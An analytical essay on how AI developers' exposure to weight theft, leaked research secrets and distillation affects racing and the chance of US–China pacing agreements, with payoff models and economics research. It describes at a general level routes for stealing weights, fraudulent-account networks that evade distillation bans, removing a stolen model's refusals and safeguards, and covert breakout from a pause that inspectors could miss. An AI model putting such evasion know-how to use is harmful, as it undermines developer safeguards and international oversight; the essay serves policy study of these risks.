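# Mutual vulnerability to theft and coordination among AI developers

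## What can be taken from an AI developer, and what rivals might agree on

The companies that build advanced AI models, and the governments behind them, may be unable to keep their work from rivals, who can steal the models, pick up the research ideas behind them, or train copies on the models' answers. This exposure might push rivals to negotiate, or it might make agreement harder to reach.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States compete with each other and with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argued that treating this competition as a race rewards speed over caution and makes AI systems less safe. An agreement to slow down might help, but whether anyone wants one depends partly on how much they could gain by going faster. That gain looks small if a rival will have the same model a few weeks later.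 Writers on internet forums had worked on this problem for some time before it became a diplomatic issue. In 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at their summits.

### Weights, secrets and outputs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that the file for a leading model takes up several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. A thief can get the file through unpatched software, a stolen password, or a supplier, by bribing or blackmailing someone with access, or by having a spy apply for a job at the developer.

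The file is worth stealing because it took so much money and work to produce. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. A thief skips all of that and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. At that time, running the model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and an expert may be able to work out the architecture from the file itself.

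Banerjee pointed out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and that a thief short of chips could not undercut the developer by selling access to the copy. The thief could still retrain the model to drop its safety restrictions, or sell the file to another government. Banerjee saw more value in stealing an unreleased model that the developer uses internally. If such a model makes its developer's research five times as fast, it might do the same for the thief. There is no need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because the developer has published them for anyone to download.

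Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train better models with the same computing power. They are far smaller than weights. Toner noted that a secret often fits into a few sentences, perhaps one, and that researchers carry secrets in their heads when they change employers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, drew on consultations with twenty experts and lists 44 routes by which such knowledge can escape. Most of these routes also threaten weights, but six apply specifically to ideas, including former employees, strangers who coax someone into talking, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, for example an employee who says too much at a conference. Hackers can also steal secrets, and Toner told the senators that in 2023 one took details of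 OpenAI's methods from the company's internal message channels.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer with two years' worth of methods that nobody else had could match a rival's model with an eighth of the computing power. Their example of a valuable secret is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published could have improved every model they trained from then on, but they would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train one, because the theft would not have given them a model to run.

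Sometimes rivals can learn a secret without stealing it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept quiet about how it worked. According to Arbel and Tokson, competitors learned the most important thing, that the approach worked, from the release alone and redirected their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after o1.

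Finally, there is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A stronger "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer trains a weaker "student" on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models; Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. A competitor can do it too if it can put questions to the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model further.

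Distillation itself is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Anthropic also does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how copiers evade these restrictions through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account as soon as the company bans it. A single question from such an account can look innocent, but the company spots the copying when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of similar questions, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

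Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, but that it lets a developer speed up or skip certain steps, above all making training data. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. A developer can protect its best model by keeping it in-house, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access to it.

In each of these cases the taker still needs compute, the hardware and running time to train and operate models. Stolen weights require the least, since the thief only has to run the model, but a thief with a tenth of the developer's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies. A distiller must train the student model, and Anthropic maintained that collecting outputs on a large scale also takes advanced chips. A stolen training method requires the most compute, because the taker has to train a whole model with it. American limits on chip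 sales to China keep coming up in the debate because chips are the one ingredient that a rival can't get by copying a file or overhearing a conversation.

### Leaders, followers and racing

The leader is the developer or state that is ahead in capability, and the follower is the one behind. The gap is how far behind the follower is, usually measured in months. Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A secure leader is one whose advances rivals cannot steal or quickly copy. Under mutual exposure, each rival can take the other's advances. Exposure can also be one-way, where the follower can take from the leader but the leader either cannot take anything from the follower or does not want what it has.

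Racing means developing as fast as possible to be first, giving up some safety to do so. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work and institutions can catch up. Arbel and Tokson would rather drop the word "race", because a race has a finish line and they see none in AI. They also think the metaphor gets the competition backwards, because a runner who speeds up widens the lead, whereas an AI leader who speeds up often makes the followers faster too. "Racing" is still a useful name for the behaviour, whether or not there is anything to win at the end.

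### Companies and states

The leader may be a company or a country, and much of the debate does not keep the two separate. American developers compete with one another for customers and staff. They also learn each other's methods when researchers change jobs or companies publish their work. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A company can turn to the law over outright theft. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips.

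States have no such court above them, and they fear more than lost sales. They are also better at stealing models. Jordan judged in *Peter Jordan's quick takes* that state actors could almost certainly steal models from any of the three biggest developers, that organised criminals and rival companies possibly could, and that most private individuals could not. So a pair of American companies and a pair of governments may both be "exposed rivals" yet face quite different risks.

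In practice the two kinds of rivalry overlap, as when one company breaking another's terms of service became a dispute between governments. In a September 2026 advisory, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies as aggressive distillers of American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies also recognised distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026). American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July. AsiaOne reported that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

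An agreement to slow down could also cover more developers if states made it rather than companies, because a government can pass laws that bind every developer on its territory. A company's promise binds only that company, and its domestic competitors may carry on.

### What counts as coordination

People who say that exposure brings rivals together can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

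The simplest form of restraint is for developers to hold back because winning is worth less, which requires no communication between them. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the reasoning. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's weights, the winner does not stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less and losing is less bad. Both effects weaken the incentive to be first. Jordan applied the idea to both companies and countries and considered the extremes. With perfect security, whoever won could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to invest and race would be huge. With no security, only a philanthropist would pay for the work. This restraint is fragile because it depends on poor security and may vanish once a developer learns to protect its models. It also leaves the parties with no rules and no habit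 of talking to each other.

An explicit agreement, by contrast, has settled terms, and the parties usually need verification, a way to check that each is keeping them. They also have to worry about breakout, when one party leaves suddenly and gains a large advantage before the others can respond. The United States and China reached two modest understandings on AI in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's account of a second, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Neither is an agreement on pacing. The United States tightened its restrictions on chips for China in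 the same week as the November meeting, and Bessent insisted that American developers had to keep their lead.

Developers can also cooperate against a rival that copies their models. After Anthropic detected distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers, it began sharing technical signs of such activity with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Exposure to copying did cause this cooperation between competitors, but its purpose is to end that exposure. It draws American companies closer to one another and sets them against the Chinese ones, so it is poor evidence that exposure leads the United States and China to negotiate.

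### Three positions

Some people argue that vulnerability to theft forces AI developers to negotiate. A leader that cannot protect its advances gains little by racing ahead, because the follower soon has them too. Its remaining way to influence the outcome is to reach an agreement with the follower. On this view, better security could do harm, because a secure leader would have less need of anyone's consent and would act alone.

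Others think theft wrecks agreements. It puts dangerous capability into more hands, possibly without the original developer's safeguards, and it makes governments angrier with each other. When the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models in April 2026, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that this could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal a model that can automate AI research, and that both countries would then race to superintelligence with no margin for safety.

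The remaining position is that a secure lead makes a deal possible. Aschenbrenner made part of this case when he argued that a lead of one or two years leaves reasonable room to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. Those who apply this to diplomacy add that a developer with a long lead can slow down while it negotiates, and that a follower who cannot catch up through theft has more reason to accept terms. Those who think mutual vulnerability to theft makes a deal more likely expect the same leader to see no need for one.

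## The case that developers who cannot keep their advances must negotiate

The argument that exposure to theft leads developers to negotiate depends on how much a developer gains by being first, and on whether reducing that gain is enough to bring rivals to an agreement.

### How theft shrinks the prize

Some algebra shows how far theft weakens the incentive to be first that the Effective Altruism Forum post described. Let W be the value of being alone ahead, L the value of being alone behind, and E the value of being level with the rival. Let q be the chance that the loser promptly steals the winner's model, which brings the two level. The winner can then expect (1 − q)W + qE and the loser (1 − q)L + qE. The gain from winning is the difference between the two:

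(1 − q)(W − L)

The value of being level with a rival, E, does not affect the gain from winning, because a successful theft leaves a developer level whether it was ahead or behind. Suppose that being alone ahead is worth 100 and being alone behind is worth 0. Without theft, the gain from winning is 100. If theft succeeds 70 percent of the time, the gain falls to 30, and a developer that would have accepted a loss of 50 to be sure of winning should no longer do so.

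This assumes that each side can steal from the other. If only the follower can steal, the prize shrinks much less. If E is 50, a leader that wins can expect 65, because the follower may steal its model, while a leader that loses gets 0, because it can't steal the follower's. The leader therefore gains 65 by winning, more than twice what it would gain if both sides could steal.

Jordan's extremes of no security and perfect security are the two ends of the formula, and real-world security lies between them. Jordan argued in *Hot Take* that each improvement in security makes investing and racing more attractive, because fewer thieves can then compete with the investor. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, similarly argued that developers would be much less tempted to race if they thought their opponents could catch up almost immediately. But someone in a related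 discussion expected every likely developer to scale up about as fast as it could anyway.

Reducing developers' fear of losing the race may matter as much as making winning less attractive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' position in the race affected how safely they chose to develop. The results support the idea that fear of falling behind promotes unsafe development, even among people who don't generally like taking risks. A developer that knows it can copy the winner has less reason to fear falling behind.

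### From a smaller prize to an agreement

A smaller prize is not by itself a reason for a government or company to sign an agreement, because it will compare what the agreement gives it with what it could get by breaking the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out four quantities for this comparison: the value of cooperating, the value of winning, the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins.

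Suppose an agreement keeps the two sides level, which is worth 50 to each, while winning a race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Suppose also that the first to break the agreement wins three times out of four, and that the race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Without theft, breaking the agreement is worth 0.85 × 75, or about 64, which is better than 50. If theft succeeds 70 percent of the time, a winner can expect 65 and a loser 35 before counting the risk of catastrophe, so breaking the agreement is worth only about 49, slightly less than cooperating. With these numbers, cooperating becomes the better choice when theft succeeds more than about 65 percent of the time.

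If both sides put E, the value of being level, at 20 rather than 50, theft would have to succeed about 94 percent of the time before either preferred to keep the agreement. A government that sees parity with its rival as nearly as bad as defeat has little use for an agreement that preserves parity, even if its developers' advances are often stolen. The value of E stops mattering only when theft is certain, because whoever breaks the agreement then ends up level with the rival anyway and has added the danger of a race.

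Some formal models of AI competition include the size of the winner's advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns a payoff of 1 to a country that wins safely, and 1 minus the winner's advantage to a country that loses safely. If the loser can steal the winner's model, that advantage is smaller and the two payoffs are closer together.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) provides the best formal support for the argument. In its model, each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for making AI more capable. The developers go faster than is good for them as a group because arriving earlier improves their chance of a commercial prize, and because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Gan uses illustrative numbers to follow three developers from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human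 scientists in every domain. They take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe if they race, compared with 69 months and a risk of about 4 percent under a common rule on research.

Gan then supposed that every developer publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research also moves everyone else forward, so each bears all of the danger that its research adds. As a result, they all slow down to the pace of the common rule.

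Instant, universal theft would have much the same effect as instant publication. The developers in Gan's model slow down without negotiating, so total exposure would make an agreement unnecessary. But Gan points out that actual open releases come with a lag and that developers keep some research private. Thieves, too, get research late and miss some of it. An agreement is useful when exposure is partial and delayed, and the prize is small enough for developers to give up but large enough that they would race without a rule.

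A leader in this position might consider slowing down alone. A second paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), examines this option for countries. In the paper, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up, and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. So a leader that leaks can slow its follower by slowing itself, which a leader that keeps everything secret can't do. After those 12 months, though, the follower overtakes it using its own research. A leader that wants a longer pause needs the follower to pause too, and this is probably the best reason for saying that an exposed leader *must* negotiate.

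### Whether the winner could dominate

The value of a sole lead also depends on what the winner could do with it. Many supporters of racing think the first country to control AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work) would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other country. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubted this, partly because of the risk of theft.

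They noted that a winner may need a large lead to dominate anyone. If AI improves in many small steps, being at step 30 might give a country power over a rival at step 15, but not over one at step 29. A large lead is hard to keep if the rival can steal the weights. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. The philosophers also expected a rival about to lose to consider sabotage, or even missile strikes on data centres.

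They summarise their argument as a game between two parties, each of which can race or hold back. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then revise them twice.

| | Supporters of racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
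| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first two versions, racing is the better choice whatever the other party does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties race although both would prefer that neither did. In the last version, a party gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

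That is true, but only barely. Racing and holding back both yield 3 if the other party holds back, but if the other party races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A cautious government would therefore race, because racing is never worse and sometimes better.

The other half of the shrinking-prize argument, that theft helps the loser, can repair this. In all three versions, a party that holds back while its rival races gets 0, but it should get more if it can steal the rival's model. Raising that payoff to 2 reverses the conclusion. Holding back is then never worse than racing, and is better when the rival races. The two philosophers warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so the 2 is only an illustration. It does show that theft has to help the loser, as well as hurt the winner, before holding back becomes the safe choice.

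Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider their case against dominance conclusive. Developers might use AI to defend themselves well enough to prevent theft, and a thief would need the skill to run and improve what it stole. They add that even if nobody can be sure of dominating, countries will need ways to verify and enforce an agreement.

### Copying without an agreement

A party that lets its rival race and then steals the result gets a comfortable payoff of 2 without agreeing to anything. AI and the danger it poses keep advancing at the rival's speed.

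A follower may even have a reason to refuse an agreement. The follower in Gan's example gets four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader, so a joint pause would cut off its main source of new ideas. It would accept only if it feared the technology, or the leader's remaining lead, more than it valued the free ideas. If each side waits for the other to go first, development might slow until one of them wants a better model for another reason, such as selling it.

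Exposure to theft could also make an agreement harder to keep. The supply of chips keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can catch up, and the less time its rival has to respond. Gan finds that this problem is worse when the two countries are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Theft narrows the gap between rivals' models, though not between their chip supplies. It therefore leaves less time to catch a cheat, even as it lowers the reward for cheating. Inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner, unless, as some people think, each side's spies already show it enough of what the other is doing.

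### Why investors pay for models that spies can steal

Jordan noticed that the argument seems to conflict with how investors behave. If governments can steal any model from the leading developers, several governments would immediately steal AGI from a company that built it, and investors should expect no return. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build AGI, and investment in AI has kept growing since. Jordan admitted being confused by this.

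Quick commercial returns explain part of it. A developer starts earning money from a model as soon as it sells access, and an intelligence agency that steals the model does not usually take the developer's customers. A rival company might, but rival companies are worse at stealing than states and have to worry about courts. The relevant q is therefore much lower for an investor than for a defence ministry. One of the LessWrong commenters similarly replied that a company would build the first model able to greatly speed up AI research mainly for commercial reasons, and that the risk of theft would not deter it much.

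The way companies treat security fits this explanation. A former member of Anthropic's security team gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. If investors thought theft would wipe out their returns, they would presumably insist on better security before paying for larger models. They pay for the larger models anyway, which suggests they expect the damage from theft to be modest or to fall on someone else.

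A lead in compute also limits how much a developer loses to theft. The formula assumes that theft brings the two sides level, but a thief with far fewer chips remains behind. Suppose that after a theft the leader's position is worth 80 and the follower's 20. If theft succeeds 70 percent of the time, the gain from winning is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60, or 72, compared with 30 if theft makes them equal and 100 if theft never succeeds. Another LessWrong commenter imagined a country with a fifth of its rival's compute that steals a model able to do most AI research. If the rival needs four months to train the next generation, the thief needs 20. This may overstate the difference, since Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, the thief would still need roughly nine months.

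This explanation weakens the hope that exposure to theft will bring the United States and China together. American limits on chip sales keep China short of compute, and the less compute China has, the less a stolen model threatens the American lead. The United States could therefore leak a lot and still have good reason to race.

Developers may also expect to have better security by the time it matters. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes plans in which a company lists the safety and security measures it will need before its models gain particular dangerous abilities, and stops advancing if those measures are not ready. An investor who believes such a plan can tolerate the theft of today's models, because the most valuable model will come later and be harder to steal. Developers' incentive to race therefore depends on the q they expect at the end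 of the race, not the one they face now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that the leading developers would probably not be able to rule out theft by states any time soon, but a developer that wrongly expects to be secure will race just as hard as one that is right.

None of these explanations covers open-weight models, which Jordan also found mysterious. Their developers spend heavily on a model and then let every competitor download it, which is like choosing a q of 1. They must benefit in some way that does not depend on being the only ones with the model, perhaps by gaining customers for other services, a reputation that attracts staff, or practice for the next model.

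Given these explanations, the shrinking-prize argument still holds, but mostly for states. If rivals can steal a model, a government that wants to dominate them loses that prize, but a company that wants to sell subscriptions loses much less. Companies build most of the models, so a government might conclude that it can't win and still find its developers moving as fast as ever, unless it is willing to restrain them.

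### What leaky research does to cooperation between firms

Economists call research knowledge that leaks to other firms a spillover. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two competing firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own cost of making each product by one and its rival's by β, which ranges from 0 if nothing leaks to 1 if everything does. The cost of research rises with the square of the amount done.

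If each firm chooses its research alone, it does this much:

(a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the two choose their research together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete for customers, each does this much:

(a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Here a is the price at which customers would stop buying altogether, A is the cost of making one unit before any research, b is how quickly the price falls as the firms produce more, and γ is how steeply research costs rise. With a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2, the formulas give these amounts of research per firm:

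| Share that leaks (β) | Each firm decides alone | The firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 |

The middle column supports the shrinking-prize argument, since a firm that decides alone does half as much research when everything leaks as when nothing does. Leaks also give the firms a reason to cooperate, because they earn more by deciding together. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin thought the extra profit could be enough to make them cooperate without a subsidy.

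When more than half of the research leaks, firms that cooperate do more research than firms that don't, because each firm's research helps the other and partners care about their joint profit. When little leaks, research is mostly a way to take customers from the other firm, so partners agree to do less of it. If AI developers behaved like this, an agreement between rivals exposed to theft would be a joint research programme, and it would speed AI up.

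The two firms in the 1988 model can only help each other with their discoveries, while Gan's developers can also cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone's stake, so they coordinate on going slower. Which model is closer to AI depends on what the developers believe. Developers who take catastrophic risk seriously would have a reason to agree on a pause, while the others would have a reason to pool their research and go faster, and leaks would strengthen the reason to pool.

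In a correction under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) added that spillovers are greater between firms in a cooperative agreement than between firms outside one. Basic research also tends to leak more than the development of a specific product. So rivals who cooperate on research should expect to become more exposed to each other, especially if they share general methods.

In theory, firms that leak also have a reason not to cooperate. A partner can hide its own expertise while absorbing everyone else's, and a firm outside the agreement can benefit without contributing. Cassiman and Veugelers (1999), in *R&D Cooperation and Spillovers*, the working-paper version of a 2002 article, examined whether the incentive to cooperate or the incentive not to was stronger among Belgian manufacturers. They used a 1993 survey and kept the 411 firms that had recently introduced new products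 or processes and answered all the relevant questions. The firms rated how much they relied on public information, such as patents, conferences and trade fairs, and how well secrecy, complexity and being first protected their own innovations. Cassiman and Veugelers then estimated how these ratings were related to the chance that a firm had a joint research project, controlling for its size and several other characteristics.

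Firms that relied more on public information were more likely to cooperate with universities and research institutes. Firms that protected their knowledge better were more likely to cooperate with suppliers and customers, the opposite of what most of the theoretical models predicted. Cassiman and Veugelers suggested that secrets often reach competitors through a shared supplier or customer, so only firms with good protection risk working closely with one. When they combined all types of partner, the effect of protection was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for whether a firm did research permanently, but it remained significant for suppliers and customers alone.

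Of the 411 Belgian firms, 185 had a joint research project, but only 33 had one with a competitor, too few for a separate analysis. *Heterogeneity in R&D cooperation strategies* (Belderbos, Carree and colleagues, 2004) covers 2,149 innovating Dutch firms, 230 of which cooperated with competitors. It uses firms' answers from 1996 to explain whom they were working with in 1998, which makes it less likely that cooperation caused the spillovers rather than the reverse.

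In the Dutch data, a firm that learned more from a given kind of partner was more likely to cooperate with that kind of partner. For competitors, the effect was less than half as large as for customers or suppliers and only weakly significant. Belderbos and colleagues attribute this to firms' worry about losing their own knowledge to a rival. These were all joint research projects, so even this weak effect is not evidence that leaks lead rivals to agree to do less. In industries where more knowledge leaked to competitors, firms were, if anything, less likely to cooperate with them, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

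## The case that theft spreads capability and makes agreements harder

People who think theft makes agreements harder worry mainly that a leading developer whose best model has just been stolen may have little time to negotiate. They also worry about who else will get a copy and what those people will do with it.

### How theft uses up a leader's time

The LessWrong commenter who imagined a thief with a fifth of its rival's compute also estimated how much negotiating time a theft would take away. In the example, the leader's AI system can automate 90 percent of AI research, and the leader is two steps away from a basically superintelligent system, one far better than people at all mental work. At full speed, each step takes the leader four months and the follower 20. If the follower steals the leader's current system, it can start on the first step at once. Without the theft, it first needs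 about 18 months to build a similar system, or 12 if things go well.

Neither side knows these numbers exactly. The leader thinks each step could take the follower from 5 to 80 months. Each side is very afraid of the other getting there first, and neither can check a promise such as "we will spend half our compute on safety". The commenter concluded that a leader that kept its weights would have 17 months to negotiate, while a leader that lost them would have 5.

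But the 5 months is the shortest time for one step, and the follower has to take two. The shortest time the leader has to plan for is therefore 10 months with a theft and 22 months without one. The table shows what this means for a leader that wants to get there first, assuming, as the commenter did, that speed is proportional to compute. The last two rows use the shortest times.

| | The follower steals the weights | The follower builds its own system |
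|---|---|---|
| Expected time until the follower has superintelligence | 40 months | 58 months |
| Shortest time the leader has to plan for | 10 months | 22 months |
| Compute the leader can spare for safety if it needs 8 months itself | 20% | 64% |
| Compute the leader can spare for safety if it needs 4 months itself | 60% | 82% |

The 12-month difference still holds after the correction, and so does the commenter's claim that a leader whose weights were not stolen could spend more than half its compute on safety. The claim that the follower could easily win is weaker, because it pairs a lucky follower with an unlucky leader. If the steps turn out to be easy, they will probably be easy for both. The leader's own estimate was 2 to 8 months per step, so if both are lucky, or both unlucky, the follower still takes at least two and a half times as long. A leader going at full speed would probably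 win even after a theft, but it would lose some of its freedom to slow down.

How much the leader loses depends on how cautious it is. A leader that planned around the expected times would still have more than three years after a theft, which is plenty of time to negotiate. A government that feared losing its independence to a superintelligent rival would probably plan for the 10 months instead.

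The result also depends on how much compute speeds up research. If four times the compute only doubles the speed, as Gan assumed, the shortest times fall to about four and a half months with theft and sixteen and a half without, close to the commenter's original figures. A leader that needed eight months could then lose to a lucky thief even if it worked at full speed.

Another commenter in the same thread described how a theft might start a race that better security would have prevented. A company with poor security builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the company, so later models are safe from theft, but China's research is also much faster, and the government races to stay ahead. If the company had been secure earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

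This commenter considered whether poor security would instead force the company to pause while it fixed the problem, but doubted this would happen in practice. Such a pause might also come too early to be of much use, before the company had the AI systems it would most want to study.

### More holders, some of them hidden

A theft can also increase the number of parties that have to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a worldwide halt. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The paper estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, but that the next country would probably need a couple of years if the United States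 and China paused together. During those years, the two governments could do most of the negotiating and bring in other countries with benefits or sanctions. A third country that stole a leading model would not need those years to catch up, so the two governments would need its consent much sooner.

Talks are more likely to fail with each extra party. If each holder of a dangerous model has an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a pause, the chance that all of them accept is 81 percent with two holders and 59 percent with five.

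Some of the holders may also be secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft, and a thief that announces it invites retaliation and tighter security. If an agreement requires each country to declare its models, the thief must either admit the theft or lie. An innocent follower can't prove that it has no copy. In the LessWrong example, a cautious leader that merely suspects a theft has to plan for 10 months rather than 22, so it loses as much time as it would from a real theft.

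Inspectors can find chips more easily than files. The verification that Scher and colleagues propose relies on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their draft allows no more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This limit might catch a country that trains a model in secret, but inspectors looking for chips would have no sign of a stolen model stored on a few hard drives until someone ran it.

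That is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors have to control what people run as well as what they train, which makes inspection more invasive. They also acknowledge that a suspected covert project could cause an agreement to collapse. National leaders might have to choose between letting the project build superintelligence first and leaving the agreement to build it themselves.

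### Breaking out of a pause

A country that secretly breaks a pause normally has to train its own model, which gives the other side time to notice and respond. If it has already stolen the leader's weights, it can skip some or all of that training. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country could break out of their agreement because it leaves existing chips in place. If the world dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but nobody could use today's AI either.

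Stolen methods can help with a breakout too. The draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10²². If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months, a capability that takes a run of 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and so would no longer require approval. A single discovery can also cut the requirement sharply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced it roughly sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of progress. Because a method that leaks to a covert project can undo limits on chips, the draft restricts research as well as training.

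### Less reason to sign, and more anger

A follower that expects to steal the leader's next model has less reason to accept limits on its own work and can hold out for better terms. The leader may not want to sign an agreement with a thief. Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies had sometimes competed legitimately, but that Americans should increasingly see their successes as part of a state-backed campaign of theft that also helps China's military. A politician who believes this will see an agreement that keeps the two countries level as a reward for stealing. Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project caused similar anger.

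Anger over copying has not stopped every agreement, however. The United States and China agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents in September 2026, the same month that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying models. But if one side turns out to be dishonest, the other loses very little from such a channel and could lose a great deal from a pause.

### Models without their safeguards

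Developers keep their models safe partly by filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring what the models do. A thief can run a stolen model without these safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can train the refusals away.

A short post on LessWrong argued that if the leading developer can't keep critical models away from people who would deploy them carelessly, almost nothing else matters. The only protections that would survive theft are those a thief has no wish to reverse. A thief would probably be happy with an aligned model, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intended, because nobody wants a model that acts against its owner. The removal of dangerous knowledge from a model might also survive. The post argued that making a model safe to steal is much harder than making one that its developer can deploy safely.

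Several readers thought this went too far. One suggested that careful developers with most of the world's compute might be able to compete with careless ones, if safety measures don't hold them back much and attackers don't have too great an advantage over defenders. Another expected a thief to stay behind the developer, but someone replied that a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends. A further objection was that a developer might fail to align its own model, which would put the world in serious trouble even without theft.

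The post's argument about safeguards is stronger than its claim that almost nothing else matters. The argument also affects what governments can usefully agree on. They could, for instance, require every developer to filter requests for help with biological weapons, but those filters would not apply to a stolen copy that someone else is running. Each government would still pay for the safeguards but get less protection from them.

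### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes such a theft and its consequences. It follows the fictional American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind. Chinese leaders think they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company will notice and improve its security, so they debate whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods.

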